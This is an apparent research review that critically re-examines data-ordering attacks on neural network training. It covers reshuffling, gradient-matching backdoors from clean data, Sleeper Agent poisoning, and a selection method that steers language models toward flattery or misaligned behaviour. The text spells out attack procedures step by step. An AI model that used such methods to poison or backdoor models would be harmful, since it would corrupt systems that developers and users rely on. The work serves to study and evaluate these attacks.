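Reordering recorded data appears to do damage on both image benchmarks, and Shumailov and colleagues present this as proof of the attack's strength, since the attacker "does nothing beyond changing the order of the batches". That description is doubtful because, in step 4 of the algorithm, the attacker discards the data the pipeline delivers after the first epoch and replays old recordings, which changes the images as well as their order.

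Image classifiers usually train with data augmentation, which crops or rotates each photograph slightly at random every time it is loaded, so the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. Over 100 epochs of CIFAR-10 without the attack, ResNet-18 would have seen up to five million versions of the 50,000 photographs. Under attack, it saw the 50,000 versions from the first epoch 100 times each. *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) distinguishes dynamic augmentation, which makes a new random draw each time, from static augmentation, which transforms the training set once and so adds no unique images. The attacker turned dynamic augmentation into static. The attack still permuted the original photographs, but its effect on the network's input was closer to replacement, because the attacker withheld almost all the augmented versions.

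Resampling restored random grouping and random augmentation in every epoch. Averaged over the four policies and three batch sizes, it removed about 95% of the accuracy loss from reordering, which fell from 12.3 points to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4 points to 1.1 on CIFAR-100. Individual CIFAR-10 runs with resampling ranged from a 0.3-point gain to a 1.6-point loss. (These averages are calculated from the accuracies because a few of the printed differences have the wrong sign.) The remaining loss is within the variation in test accuracy that Shumailov and colleagues report for the image tasks, a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points.

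They acknowledge that resampling "has a significant impact" and connect the result to their theorem about sorted gradients, in which harm depends on how much the batch gradients vary. The theorem can explain why reordering is weak on resampled data, but not why it was strong on recorded data. In both sets of runs the batches were random mixtures of 32, 64 or 128 images, so the variation between them should have been about the same.

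Frozen augmentation fits the other figures better. The reordered CIFAR-10 models scored above 99% on their training data, compared with 95.5% for the unattacked model. They fitted the training images more closely and generalised worse, as one would expect of a network trained repeatedly on the same pictures. With resampled data, training accuracy returned to between 95% and 97%. The news classifier, which had no image augmentation to freeze, was the only one that reordering did not harm.

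In *Patch augmentation* (2019), a small ResNet trained without augmentation reached 80.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a somewhat larger one reached 52.21% on CIFAR-100. The reordered models of 2021 scored about the same, at 78–80% and 51–54%, though the match is partly luck because the networks differ. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) tabulates published results in which training without augmentation lowered accuracy by about 6 points for one very deep ResNet on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 18 points for four networks on CIFAR-100. The reordered models lost more, 12 and 21 points, so the loss of augmentation may not explain the whole drop. Frozen crops and rotations could also be worse than none, because they distort the training images but not the test images, and add no variety.

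The batches were frozen too, and resampling unfroze both at once, so the 2021 runs don't show how much each contributed. A control in another paper, *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), suggests that frozen batches matter much less. With random augmentation, a ResNet-18 reached 95.25% on CIFAR-10 even though it received the same batches of 128 in the same order every epoch. Shuffling every epoch did slightly better, which the paper attributes to batch normalisation. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026), a small network learning a logical function from 256 examples showed no clear benefit from reshuffling every epoch instead of repeating one order.

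The 2021 results lack the control needed to settle how much the sorting contributed, which is an unattacked run that replays the recorded batches in random order. If that run scored about 79% on CIFAR-10, the sorting contributed almost nothing. Without it, the resampled runs give the better estimate of how much reordering alone can degrade these models, which is about one point.

An attacker who tampers with the pipeline after augmentation could still cause the harm seen in the recorded runs, replaying stale images to lower the model's accuracy by many points. Controlling only the order in which the program reads files from disk would not be enough, because it augments each image after reading it.

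Reshuffling, by contrast, was just as destructive on CIFAR-10 with fresh data, so the regrouping itself did the harm. On CIFAR-100, the effect of fresh data depended on the batch size. With batches of 32, it reduced the accuracy loss from between 44 and 58 points to between 13 and 19, so some of the damage came from the replayed recordings. With batches of 128, it reduced the loss only from about 64 points to between 57 and 62. Shumailov and colleagues do not explain why larger batches fared worse.

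Research on curriculum learning gives further reason to doubt that difficulty order alone does much. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tested thousands of orderings and found that random order did as well as or better than both easy-first and hard-first order on standard benchmarks. Easy-first order helped when training time was short or the data noisy, but hard-first order did not. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) divided the training data into five groups by difficulty and tried them in several sequences, which made little difference to the accuracy of ResNet-18. These schedules are much gentler than the attack, which cuts a strictly sorted list into batches. In the 2020 experiments, for instance, each stage shuffled its examples, so every batch was a random mixture of the examples allowed at that stage. The attack's fine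 sorting appears to be what ruins a model.

### Single runs and an unusual optimiser

The 2021 figures come from one run per condition. The accompanying standard deviations are 1 to 3 points for the image tasks and up to 15 points for the text task. The 60-point loss on CIFAR-10 is far outside that range. The AG News results are less certain, because a 25-point loss is less than twice the 15-point standard deviation, and changes of a point in either direction are not meaningful.

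It is also unclear which epoch some of the figures describe. The note to the results gives two rules for choosing it, lowest test loss and best test accuracy. The first cannot have been used for the CIFAR-10 reordering runs with batches of 32. Their reported test losses are all above 2.0, but every attack begins with the same honest epoch, which ended with a test loss of 1.80 to 1.93 in the reshuffled runs at that batch size. The note also places the best reshuffled result in the first epoch for every benchmark. That fits CIFAR-10 but not all of CIFAR-100, where one reshuffled model has a training accuracy of 99.8%, which a ResNet-50 could hardly reach in one epoch.

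Reporting results from the best epoch makes an attack look milder than reporting results from the final model. The best epoch is a fair measure for someone who saves a copy after each epoch and uses separate validation data to choose the best one. These figures seem to choose by test accuracy instead, which slightly overstates the accuracy of all the models, including the unattacked ones.

The optimiser settings for CIFAR-10 probably made the victim unusually fragile. The search covered learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, but the published plots for victims trained with Adam show only 0.1, which is 100 times Adam's usual rate. The unattacked ResNet-18 reached 90.5% accuracy, nearly five points below the 95.25% of the fixed-batch ResNet-18 in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. In theory, a permutation can do less harm at a lower learning rate, so a test at ordinary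 settings would be important.

Adam's other settings also look odd. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The usual decay rates are 0.9 for the gradient and 0.999 for the squared gradient, so old values fade from the first average much faster than from the second. Shumailov and colleagues list 0.99 and 0.9, which reverses this.

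Sorted data can make Adam take oversized steps when its decay rates are 0.99 for the gradient average and 0.9 for the squared-gradient average. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time and drops to 0.1 when the attacker moves from high-loss batches to low-loss ones. Fifty steps later, the gradient average is still 0.64, while the square root of the squared-gradient average has fallen to 0.12. Adam then takes steps about 5.2 times the learning rate, compared with about 0.11 times with the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. The low-high policy causes the same kind of drop at the end of each epoch, when the hardest batches are followed by the easiest.

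This may have worsened the collapse on CIFAR-10, unless the paper lists the two numbers in the wrong order. It cannot be the whole explanation, because reshuffling also harmed the CIFAR-100 and AG News models, which were trained with SGD.

### One attacked epoch

Shumailov and colleagues simulated an attacker with only brief access by attacking a single epoch, the tenth, of a 100-epoch ResNet-18 run with a LeNet-5 surrogate. All other epochs used random order. They treat this as an availability attack.

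The experiments tested the four loss-based policies with reshuffling, low-high order with whole batches, and batches that each held images of only one class. The single-class batches did the most damage. They reset much of the progress from the first nine epochs, and the model was still behind the unattacked one at the end of the run. Low-high reordering at epoch 10 left accuracy about 3 points lower at epoch 100.

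Sorting by class requires only the labels, not a surrogate model. It is an extreme ordering for the same reason that reshuffling by loss is. *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods* (2022) uses fixed single-class batches as a research tool because averaging within such a batch does not cancel the differences between classes.

If an attack only returned the model to its starting state, the victim would lose 10 epochs out of 100 and could make them up. A deficit that lasts 90 epochs would mean that the attacked epoch left the parameters worse than a fresh start, or that the learning-rate schedule had advanced too far before the model recovered. The reported results don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't include the most direct measure of delay, the number of extra epochs the victim would need to match the unattacked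 run.

The 3-point accuracy drop from reordering one epoch is hard to reconcile with the resampled runs, where low-high reordering in every epoch after the first reduced accuracy by 0 to 1.3 points. One attacked epoch should not reduce accuracy more than 99 attacked epochs do. Some of the difference could come from the reporting, since accuracy was measured at epoch 100 in the one-epoch experiment but at the best epoch in the others. But 3 points is also within the ordinary variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that a single reordered epoch does lasting harm. The main evidence for a lasting effect comes from the single-class batches.

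### Newer order-only attacks

No other group seems to have published a rerun of the 2021 accuracy experiments. Two 2026 papers test different ways of doing harm by reordering alone, and their results differ widely.

The attack that Li and colleagues published in September 2026 targets rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. When a ReLU outputs zero, no gradient flows through it. A unit that outputs zero for every training example is called dead, and SGD can no longer correct its incoming weights. A network with many dead units has less capacity to learn.

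The attacker tries to push units towards that state at the start of training by choosing a short prefix of images for the network to see first. Starting with an empty prefix, they take each remaining image in a pool of 5,000, train a copy of the victim's initial network on the current prefix followed by that image, and sum the weights in one chosen layer. The image that gives the smallest sum joins the prefix, and the search repeats from the initial parameters. The attacker uses this sum instead of the loss because smaller weights make negative inputs more likely. The rest of the 60,000 training images follow the finished prefix.

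Li and colleagues tested prefixes of 20, 50, 75 and 100 images on a fully connected network trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard, easy dataset. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| After epoch | No attack | 20 images | 50 images | 75 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.96 | 93.02 | 92.73 | 91.95 | 92.06 |
| 2 | 95.45 | 94.77 | 94.20 | 93.77 | 93.82 |
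| 3 | 95.35 | 95.31 | 94.85 | 94.59 | 94.42 |
| 4 | 95.62 | 95.42 | 95.15 | 95.23 | 94.85 |
| 5 | 95.93 | 95.39 | 95.67 | 95.27 | 95.04 |

With 100 chosen images, accuracy after five epochs was 95.04% instead of 95.93%, which meant about a fifth more test errors. All the attacked models kept learning. The gap was widest after the second epoch, at about 1.7 points for the 75-image prefix, and had narrowed by the fifth.

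All of these runs used the same random seed. The drop in final accuracy does not grow steadily with the length of the prefix. It was 0.54 points with 20 images and 0.26 with 50, which suggests that chance accounts for a few tenths of a point. The evaluation measured only accuracy, so it did not test whether the prefix killed any units as intended.

The search takes a lot of computation for such a small effect. If each update uses one image, building a 100-image prefix by the published procedure takes about 25 million updates, because every trial replays the whole prefix. An attacker who saved the model after each chosen image would still need about 495,000, compared with the 300,000 example gradients computed in five epochs of ordinary training. A poisoning version, which adds 200 synthetic images labelled as one digit to a shuffled training set, did far more damage, leaving most models at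 86–88% accuracy.

*The Order Is The Message* reports a much more dramatic result on an artificial task. A small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, had to learn addition modulo 9,973, in which the sum wraps round to zero when it reaches 9,973. It trained on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Four copies of the model started from identical parameters and used the same pairs, and only the order differed:

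| Order of the training pairs | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| New random shuffle every epoch | memorised completely | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| One random order, repeated | high | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| Sorted by remainder modulo 99, repeated | high | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| Sorted by the correct answer, repeated | 0.02% after 5,000 epochs | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

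Sorting by the answer, which kept the model at chance for the entire run, is the clearest case so far of a permutation that stops a network from learning. Each batch of 256 pairs covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers, so every update pulled the output towards answers that were wrong for the next batch. This resembles the single-class batches of 2021, but the attacker neither replayed augmented images nor exploited batch normalisation, because the task had no augmentation and the network used normalisation that does not depend on the batch. The learning rate was 0.001, an ordinary value for this type of optimiser.

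Repeating an order was not harmful in itself. Two of the repeated orders produced models that generalised, while ordinary shuffling produced one that only memorised. An attacker would have to choose the right order for the task, and the useful orders here depended on the arithmetic of the problem.

The failure is limited evidence of how much reordering can harm training. The task has 9,973 possible answers with about 30 training pairs for each, which makes sorting by answer unusually severe. The sorted run also used a single seed. *The Order Is The Message* cites cost and agreement with earlier work, including the 2021 attack, as its reasons for not repeating the run. Because it relied partly on that agreement, the result can't count as an independent check on those earlier experiments.

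## Can clean data implant a backdoor?

Shumailov and colleagues implanted backdoors in small classifiers using only genuine, correctly labelled examples. Their best result came close to ordinary poisoning, but it used a trigger that altered 30% of the image. Another trigger of the same size barely worked, and results varied widely with the target class and the batch size. They call the technique batch-order backdooring, although it is a form of batch replacement.

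### Imitating a poisoned update

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label any photograph with a red pixel as a dog. In ordinary poisoning, the model trains on red-pixel photographs labelled "dog", and a gradient step on them makes that label more likely when the pixel is present. But the update rule uses only a batch's average gradient, so if a batch of untouched photographs had the same average gradient, training on it would change the parameters in the same way.

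Gradient matching is the search for such a batch. Shumailov and colleagues carry it out by random sampling:

1. The attacker copies some training photographs, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the target label. The victim never trains on these copies.
2. The attacker computes the gradient that the copies would produce at the current parameters, using the victim itself in the white-box version and a surrogate in the black-box version.
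3. The attacker draws 300 random batches of genuine photographs and computes the gradient of each.
4. The attacker feeds the victim the batch whose gradient is closest to that of the triggered copies.
5. For the next attack batch, the attacker repeats the search at the new parameters.

If X̂ stands for the triggered copies and X for a candidate batch, the attacker is looking for

$$\min_{X}\;\big\|\nabla \hat L(\hat X, \theta_k) - \nabla \hat L(X, \theta_k)\big\|^2$$

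Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate η is 0.1, and the triggered copies would have the gradient (1, −2). The attacker draws four candidate batches. The last column gives the approximate change in the triggered copies' loss after a training step on each batch, which is −η times the dot product of the batch's gradient with (1, −2).

| Candidate | Gradient | Squared distance from (1, −2) | Change in the loss on the triggered copies |
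|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 6.5 | +0.05 |
| B | (−0.5, −1) | 3.25 | −0.15 |
| C | (1.5, −1) | 1.25 | −0.35 |
| D | (2, 1) | 10 | 0 |

The attacker picks C, a batch of ordinary photographs. Training on it lowers the loss on the triggered copies by about 70% of the 0.5 reduction that training on the copies themselves would have produced.

In the black-box experiments on images, the victim was a VGG16 network and the surrogate a ResNet-18. Their gradients have different lengths, so the attacker cannot compare one with the other. The attacker compares gradients only within the surrogate and assumes that a batch imitating the poisoned update there will have a similar effect on the victim.

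Shumailov and colleagues found that the attack worked best when part of each attack batch, up to 30%, was ordinary random examples. Choosing more of the batch gives a closer match but conflicts more with normal training.

"Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks" samples 300 candidates for each attack batch, as a compromise between accuracy and computation. In its test with batches of 32, the matching error fell quickly over the first hundred samples and slowly after that. After 700 samples the error was still roughly three-quarters of its starting value, so the chosen batches only crudely imitated the backdoor gradient. Each attack batch takes 300 gradient computations, and an epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32 takes 1,563, so ten attack batches take about as much computation as two epochs of training.

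### Changing the answer for one picture

In a simpler attack without a trigger, the attacker picks one picture and a wrong class, then chooses clean batches whose gradient matches the one the picture would produce with the wrong label. Shumailov and colleagues trained four image classifiers on clean data for 10 epochs, then gave each one 95 matched batches. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 assigned the picture to the wrong class after 3 to 5 batches, MobileNet after about 10 and VGG-16 after about 50. All four lost at most 10% of their accuracy.

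The experiment used one random picture per network, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. A loss of up to 10% is also large for an attack that changes a single answer.

The slow result for VGG-16 contrasts with the trigger experiments on the same architecture, where most models converged after 3 to 5 attack batches. This may be because an ordinary picture resembles other training pictures of its true class, so the genuine examples in every batch keep training the model to classify it correctly. Genuine data contains no photographs overlaid with a flag, so training on it does little to counteract the attack on those images.

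### Results with triggers

In the main trigger experiments, Shumailov and colleagues attacked a VGG16 network after ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10. One trigger clears the top part of the image and puts nine white lines there. The other spreads a flag-like pattern over the whole image. The table gives trigger accuracy, the percentage of triggered test images that the model classifies as the target class, with the standard deviation across target classes.

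| Condition | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Ordinary poisoning | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| Flag, white-box | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Flag, black-box | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| Nine lines, white-box | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| Nine lines, black-box | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

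Clean training scores about 10% because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class. The flag trigger clearly worked, even in the black-box version. On images without a trigger, the attacked models scored between 78% and 83%, about the same as the cleanly trained ones at 80% to 82%, so ordinary test accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

The paper's introduction summarises these results as 91% for the white-box attacker and 68% for the black-box one, but these are the best figures for each and come from different batch sizes. With batches of 32, the black-box attacker, which has no access to the victim, scored 35 points lower than the white-box one. With batches of 128, the gap was about one point, but both attacks had standard deviations of around 20 points.

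The nine-line trigger was much less effective. Its black-box version raised trigger accuracy by only about 6 or 7 points. The white-box version with batches of 32 raised it by 23 points, but the total error on triggered images rose by only 10, from 30.7% to 40.8%. Most of the remaining 13 points must have come from images that the clean model already got wrong, which the attack steered towards the target class. This agrees with the paper's description of the method as controlling the model's decision when the model makes a mistake.

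Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a small text classifier that averages word vectors, using a trigger of 50 commas. With batches of 32, trigger accuracy reached 69% ± 24 white-box and 58% ± 20 black-box, against 16% for clean training. With batches of 128, it fell to 5% and 3%. The white-box attack with batches of 32 also lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.8% to 78.5%. They suggest that text is harder to attack because the model sums over word vectors and not every word occurs in every class. They warn that the figures are specific to this architecture.

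### Gaps in the evidence

The paper gives three different accounts of how many attack batches the image models received. According to the main text, the attacker injected up to 20 batches per 50,000 natural examples for 10 epochs and then another 80, for a total of up to 280. The note to the results describes 10 epochs of normal training followed by 10 attack batches. An appendix gives the same schedule as the main text, except that it ends with 90 batches instead of 80. With batches of 32, searching for 280 attack batches would take about as much computation as 54 epochs of training, while the model itself trained for only 10.

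Using so few batches makes the attack harder to detect and reduces the effort it takes. If the attacker adds ten batches of 32 images to ten honest epochs, those 320 images make up less than 0.1% of the examples the model sees, and hardly any image is used noticeably more often than the rest. Shumailov and colleagues call their method replacement, but an attack this small might not need to repeat any image. An attacker limited to permutations could, in principle, build a few matched batches from images not yet used in the current epoch. Shumailov and colleagues did not test this, and their results don't show whether the backdoor would still work with fewer images to choose from.

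All the reported models finished training on attack batches. The paper gives no results for models that were then trained on clean data, so it is unclear how long the backdoor lasts. An attacker who controls the last few updates is much more likely to succeed than one who loses access halfway through.

The victim models were also far from fully trained, with test accuracy around 80% and training accuracy between 86% and 97%. As a network fits its training set, the gradients of most genuine examples shrink towards zero, which makes it harder for the attacker to use them to imitate a large poisoned update. The attack might therefore be weaker against a model trained for 100 or 200 epochs, as the models in the accuracy experiments were.

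The paper also gives one set of figures for clean training without naming the trigger it tested. The choice of trigger can matter because some triggers work even on cleanly trained models. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024) describes CleanSheet, a method that uses knowledge of part of the training set to find patterns a cleanly trained model already associates with a class, without changing the data or the training. A fair test of a backdoor measures the same trigger on both a clean model and the attacked one.

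A simpler mechanism could also explain part of the effect. Every triggered copy carries the target label, so the gradient that the attacker imitates includes a general push towards the target class. A genuine batch with many images of that class produces a similar push. This would change the model's answers most on images it is unsure about, which probably include images covered by a flag pattern. The paper does not report two tests that would help to check this. Training on randomly chosen images of the target class would show how much the attacker's search for matching images adds. Testing the model on a trigger that the attacker had not used would show whether it had learned the flag itself or just a default answer for strange images.

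### How many samples does a match need?

An appendix to the 2021 paper estimates how many random batches an attacker must draw to find a good match. It assumes that batches are large enough for their gradients to follow a normal distribution. For a model with one parameter, let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the batch gradients, t the gradient to imitate and ε the tolerance. A single random batch lands within ε of t with probability

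$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t+\varepsilon-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\varepsilon-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All n batches miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to an acceptable chance of failure, p, gives

$$n = \frac{\ln p}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With a tolerance of 0.1σ and 95% confidence, the attacker needs about 36 samples if the target gradient lies at the mean. If it lies three standard deviations away, the attacker needs about 3,300, or 3,400 by the paper's simplified formula for small tolerances. The 300 samples used in the experiments are enough for targets up to about two standard deviations from the mean.

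The same formula helps explain why larger batches weakened the white-box attack. Averaging over more examples brings batch gradients closer to the mean, so unusual gradients are harder to find. Suppose that with batches of 32, the target lies 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the tolerance is 0.1 standard deviations. The attacker needs about 114 samples. With batches of 128, the standard deviation is half as large, so the same target is 3 standard deviations away, the tolerance is 0.2 standard deviations, and the attacker needs about 1,600 samples. The black-box results with the flag don't follow this pattern, but their spread is too wide to say much about batch size.

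Shumailov and colleagues also write that the attack becomes more effective as the training set grows. This would be true of an exhaustive search, which would have more batches to choose from, but an attacker who draws 300 random batches gains little from a larger set of similar examples, because the distribution of batch gradients stays about the same.

The appendix's argument fails for real networks, which have millions of parameters. It first transforms the gradients so that their k coordinates are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. It then gives a formula for a supposedly sufficient number of samples, but that number only makes it likely that every coordinate is matched by some sample, and different samples may match different coordinates. The attacker trains on one batch at a time, so they need a single batch that matches all the coordinates. Because the coordinates are independent,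 the chance that a random batch does this is the product of the chances of matching each one.

The next table compares the two requirements for a target at the mean, with a tolerance of 0.1 in every coordinate and 95% confidence.

| Coordinates | Samples needed for each coordinate to have a match somewhere | Samples needed for one batch to match them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 44 | 471 |
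| 10 | 64 | about 290 billion |
| 1 million | 202 | beyond any possible search |

The paper's formula can't be right, because it implies that about 200 random batches are enough to match all of a million coordinates to within a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiments also contradict it, since the matching error was still large after 700 samples with an ordinary network.

The formula also requires a non-singular covariance matrix, which means that batch gradients must vary in every direction. The appendix gives an example where every gradient has the form (x, 2x). No amount of sampling will produce (1, 1), and the closest possible gradient is off by a total of 0.5 across the two coordinates. Neural networks usually don't meet this requirement. The gradients of 50,000 fixed images can vary in at most 49,999 independent directions, while a network such as VGG16 has millions of parameters.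 The attacker therefore can't produce most conceivable updates, however long the search.

### Why a rough match can be enough

The attacker doesn't need to reproduce the poisoned update exactly, only to lower the loss on triggered images. Let g be the gradient of a genuine batch and t the gradient of the triggered copies. A small step against g changes the triggered loss by about −η t·g, so any batch with a positive dot product helps. The squared distance expands to

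$$\|t-g\|^2 = \|t\|^2 - 2\,t\cdot g + \|g\|^2$$

If g is closer to t than the zero vector is, the left side is less than ‖t‖², so t·g must be positive. A batch therefore moves the model in the attacker's direction whenever its update is closer to the poisoned update than no update would be. In the two-parameter example, ‖t‖² is 5, and candidates B and C pass this test. Candidate B is a poor match, at a squared distance of 3.25, but it still lowers the triggered loss.

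Errors also matter less over several batches. The part of each update that points along t always has the same sign, so it accumulates, while the unwanted parts point in different directions and partly cancel. The attacker searches again at the current parameters before every attack batch, so earlier mistakes do not make the next target out of date. Similarly, Shumailov and colleagues report that in their experiments the network learned the poison over a few batches even when individual matches contained mistakes.

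This argument explains how the attacker can make progress towards the backdoor, but it doesn't guarantee success. Ordinary batches may push the model the other way, and a weak push may affect only images that the model classifies with low confidence. For that reason, a trigger that covers much of the image probably makes the attack easier. But the nine-line trigger altered as much of the image as the flag and did far worse, so size alone does not determine the result.

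### A better search

No later study seems to have implanted a triggered backdoor purely by choosing unmodified examples. The closest follow-up is *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2021 paper. It kept the gradient matching but replaced the random search.

Their attack is hidden in AugMix, an augmentation method that applies several random chains of transformations to an image and blends the results with the original. The blending weights are continuous, so the attacker can adjust them by gradient descent until the augmented batch has a gradient close to that of a batch containing the trigger. Unmodified AugMix could have produced each of the resulting images, and the labels stay correct. The method is not a data-ordering attack, because the attacker changes the training images.

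Rance and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 10 clean epochs and then 10 attack batches, which matches the shorter of the 2021 accounts. They used 200 steps of gradient descent per batch and the same flag-like trigger. Trigger accuracy was 84.7% with batches of 32, 89.9% with 64 and 95.8% with 128. Ordinary accuracy fell from about 84% to between 79% and 80%.

Larger batches helped this attack, whereas they hurt the white-box random search. Each image had 21 adjustable numbers, so the attacker had 672 in a batch of 32 and 2,688 in a batch of 128. When Rance and colleagues sampled the AugMix settings at random instead of optimising them, the match hardly improved. This supports the view that random search was a major limit on the 2021 attack.

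They describe their method as significantly better than the earlier one, but their best figure is 95.8%, against 91.0% for the earlier method, with a standard deviation of 13. The two experiments also used different networks. The surrogate in the later experiment had the same architecture as the victim, which probably helped.

### Attacks that perturb the data

Gradient matching also works for an attacker who has no control over the training run. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) alters the pixels of a small number of training images, by at most 16 levels out of 255, until the gradient of these images points in the same direction as that of triggered ones. It measures the match by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ignores their lengths. The victim downloads the altered images with the rest of the data, shuffles everything at random and trains from scratch.

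On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 images. When a small patch appeared on images of one chosen class, a ResNet-18 classified 85 ± 6% of them as the attacker's target class, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92%. On the much larger ImageNet, Souri and colleagues altered 0.05% of the images and succeeded 44% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2021 trigger accuracies, which cover test images of every class, including the target class. Still, the victim model here was better trained, the trigger was smaller and the attacker needed no access during training.

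In their experiments, the attack also succeeded less often when the pixels could be changed less. Success fell from 85% to 63% when the limit on pixel changes was lowered from 16 levels to 12, and to 37% when it was lowered to 8. At a limit of zero, the training set would be unchanged and the victim would be training normally.

Choosing the right examples also helped in Sleeper Agent, where altering the images with the largest gradients instead of random ones raised attack success from 59% to 85%. Retraining the surrogate while crafting the images raised success from 63% to 85%, because perturbations designed for one set of parameters become less suitable as the model learns. An ordering attacker with live access avoids this problem by matching gradients at the model's current parameters.

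The attacker's knowledge of the model also made a large difference. With a single ResNet-18 surrogate, the altered images succeeded against other architectures about 30% of the time. Using several surrogates, none with the victim's architecture, raised the average to 54%, similar to the black-box results with the flag trigger.

Other attacks insert or alter a small amount of data while keeping the labels plausible. *Narcissus* (2022) needs only examples of the target class and inserts crafted images amounting to 0.05% of the training set. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) assumes the attacker supplies the data for one class, and improves the attack by choosing "hard" examples to poison instead of random ones, though it still has to alter them. In language models, *Winter Soldier* (2025) implanted a secret response to a secret prompt during pretraining, using crafted passages that mix unrelated words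 and word fragments. Unlike genuine training examples that an attacker has merely selected, these passages would look obviously strange to a reader.

### Attacks that only select the data

The nearest modern relative of gradient matching selects genuine text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced Logit-Linear Selection, which picks a subset of a dataset so that a language model trained on it behaves as if it had received a chosen instruction, such as one telling it to flatter the user. The data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For each pair, the attacker computes a score with a teacher model:

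$$w = \big[\log p(y^+\mid x,s) - \log p(y^-\mid x,s)\big] - \big[\log p(y^+\mid x) - \log p(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

The score measures how much the instruction increases the teacher's preference for y⁺ over y⁻. If the two responses have log-probabilities of −20 and −21 without the instruction, and −17 and −22 with it, the gap grows from 1 to 5, so the pair scores 4. In a dataset of high-scoring pairs, many examples push the model slightly in the same direction, even if none looks suspicious on its own.

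*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, once to promote flattery and once to promote misaligned behaviour. Every student model trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than it had before training, and more than it did after training on a random subset. The effect carried over to models different from the teacher, and surrogate-based attacks on images also require this kind of transfer.

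Like batch replacement, Logit-Linear Selection controls which examples the model trains on, but it discards about 97% of the pairs before training and does not depend on the order of the rest. It produces a general tendency with no trigger, so it does not show that selection can hide a behaviour until a particular input appears. The experiment also altered the data by cutting every response to 20 tokens.

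## Can the order make a model treat groups of people differently?

The order of training data can make small classifiers treat groups differently. In 2023, researchers shifted a model's accuracy between groups of men and women by reordering the data in a single epoch at the end of training, without adding or removing any. The best-known example of a biased order instead depends on which data the model sees first, and nobody seems to have tested it.

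### Ten rich men and ten poor women

One example, from the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, is a secretly sexist credit-scoring system whose training starts with ten rich men and ten poor women. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher and co-author of the 2021 attack paper, expected "initialisation bias" from these first examples to make the system sexist.

Neither the post nor the paper tested this, and Shumailov and colleagues left fairness to future work. Anderson still presented the example on his website as something an attacker can do. The writer Cory Doctorow repeated it in 2022 in Pluralistic's *Attacking machine learning training by re-ordering data* and concluded that a bias audit would also have to cover the order of the data.

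The twenty examples would bias the model at first. Suppose a model's only input is sex, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The model multiplies this number by a weight and converts the result into the probability that someone is a good credit risk. The weight starts at zero, so everyone gets 50%. In the first twenty examples, every man is a good credit risk and every woman is a bad one, so one update on all of them at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.05. Men now get about 51.2% and women about 48.8%.

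The thought experiment also assumes that later examples don't erase this gap, but in the toy model they do. If sex and creditworthiness are unrelated in the rest of the data, each further update removes about 2.5% of the remaining weight on average, so half of it is gone after 27 updates. In a neural network, the first few steps could in principle influence which low point of the loss function training reaches. Experiments would be needed to show whether twenty examples are enough to do that.

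### Fairness changes with the shuffle

The closest evidence comes from *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023), which studies why retraining the same model often changes how it treats different groups, even when its overall performance stays about the same. The paper compares results for men and women on three tasks: predicting whether a Californian earns more than $50,000, whether a Californian has a job, and whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling.

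Their main measure was average odds, which compares the model's errors across two groups. For the income task, it uses two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of high earners whom the model correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of lower earners whom it mistakes for high earners. Average odds is the mean of the gaps between women and men in these two rates:

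$$\text{average odds} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|\mathrm{TPR}_{w} - \mathrm{TPR}_{m}\big| + \big|\mathrm{FPR}_{w} - \mathrm{FPR}_{m}\big|\Big)$$

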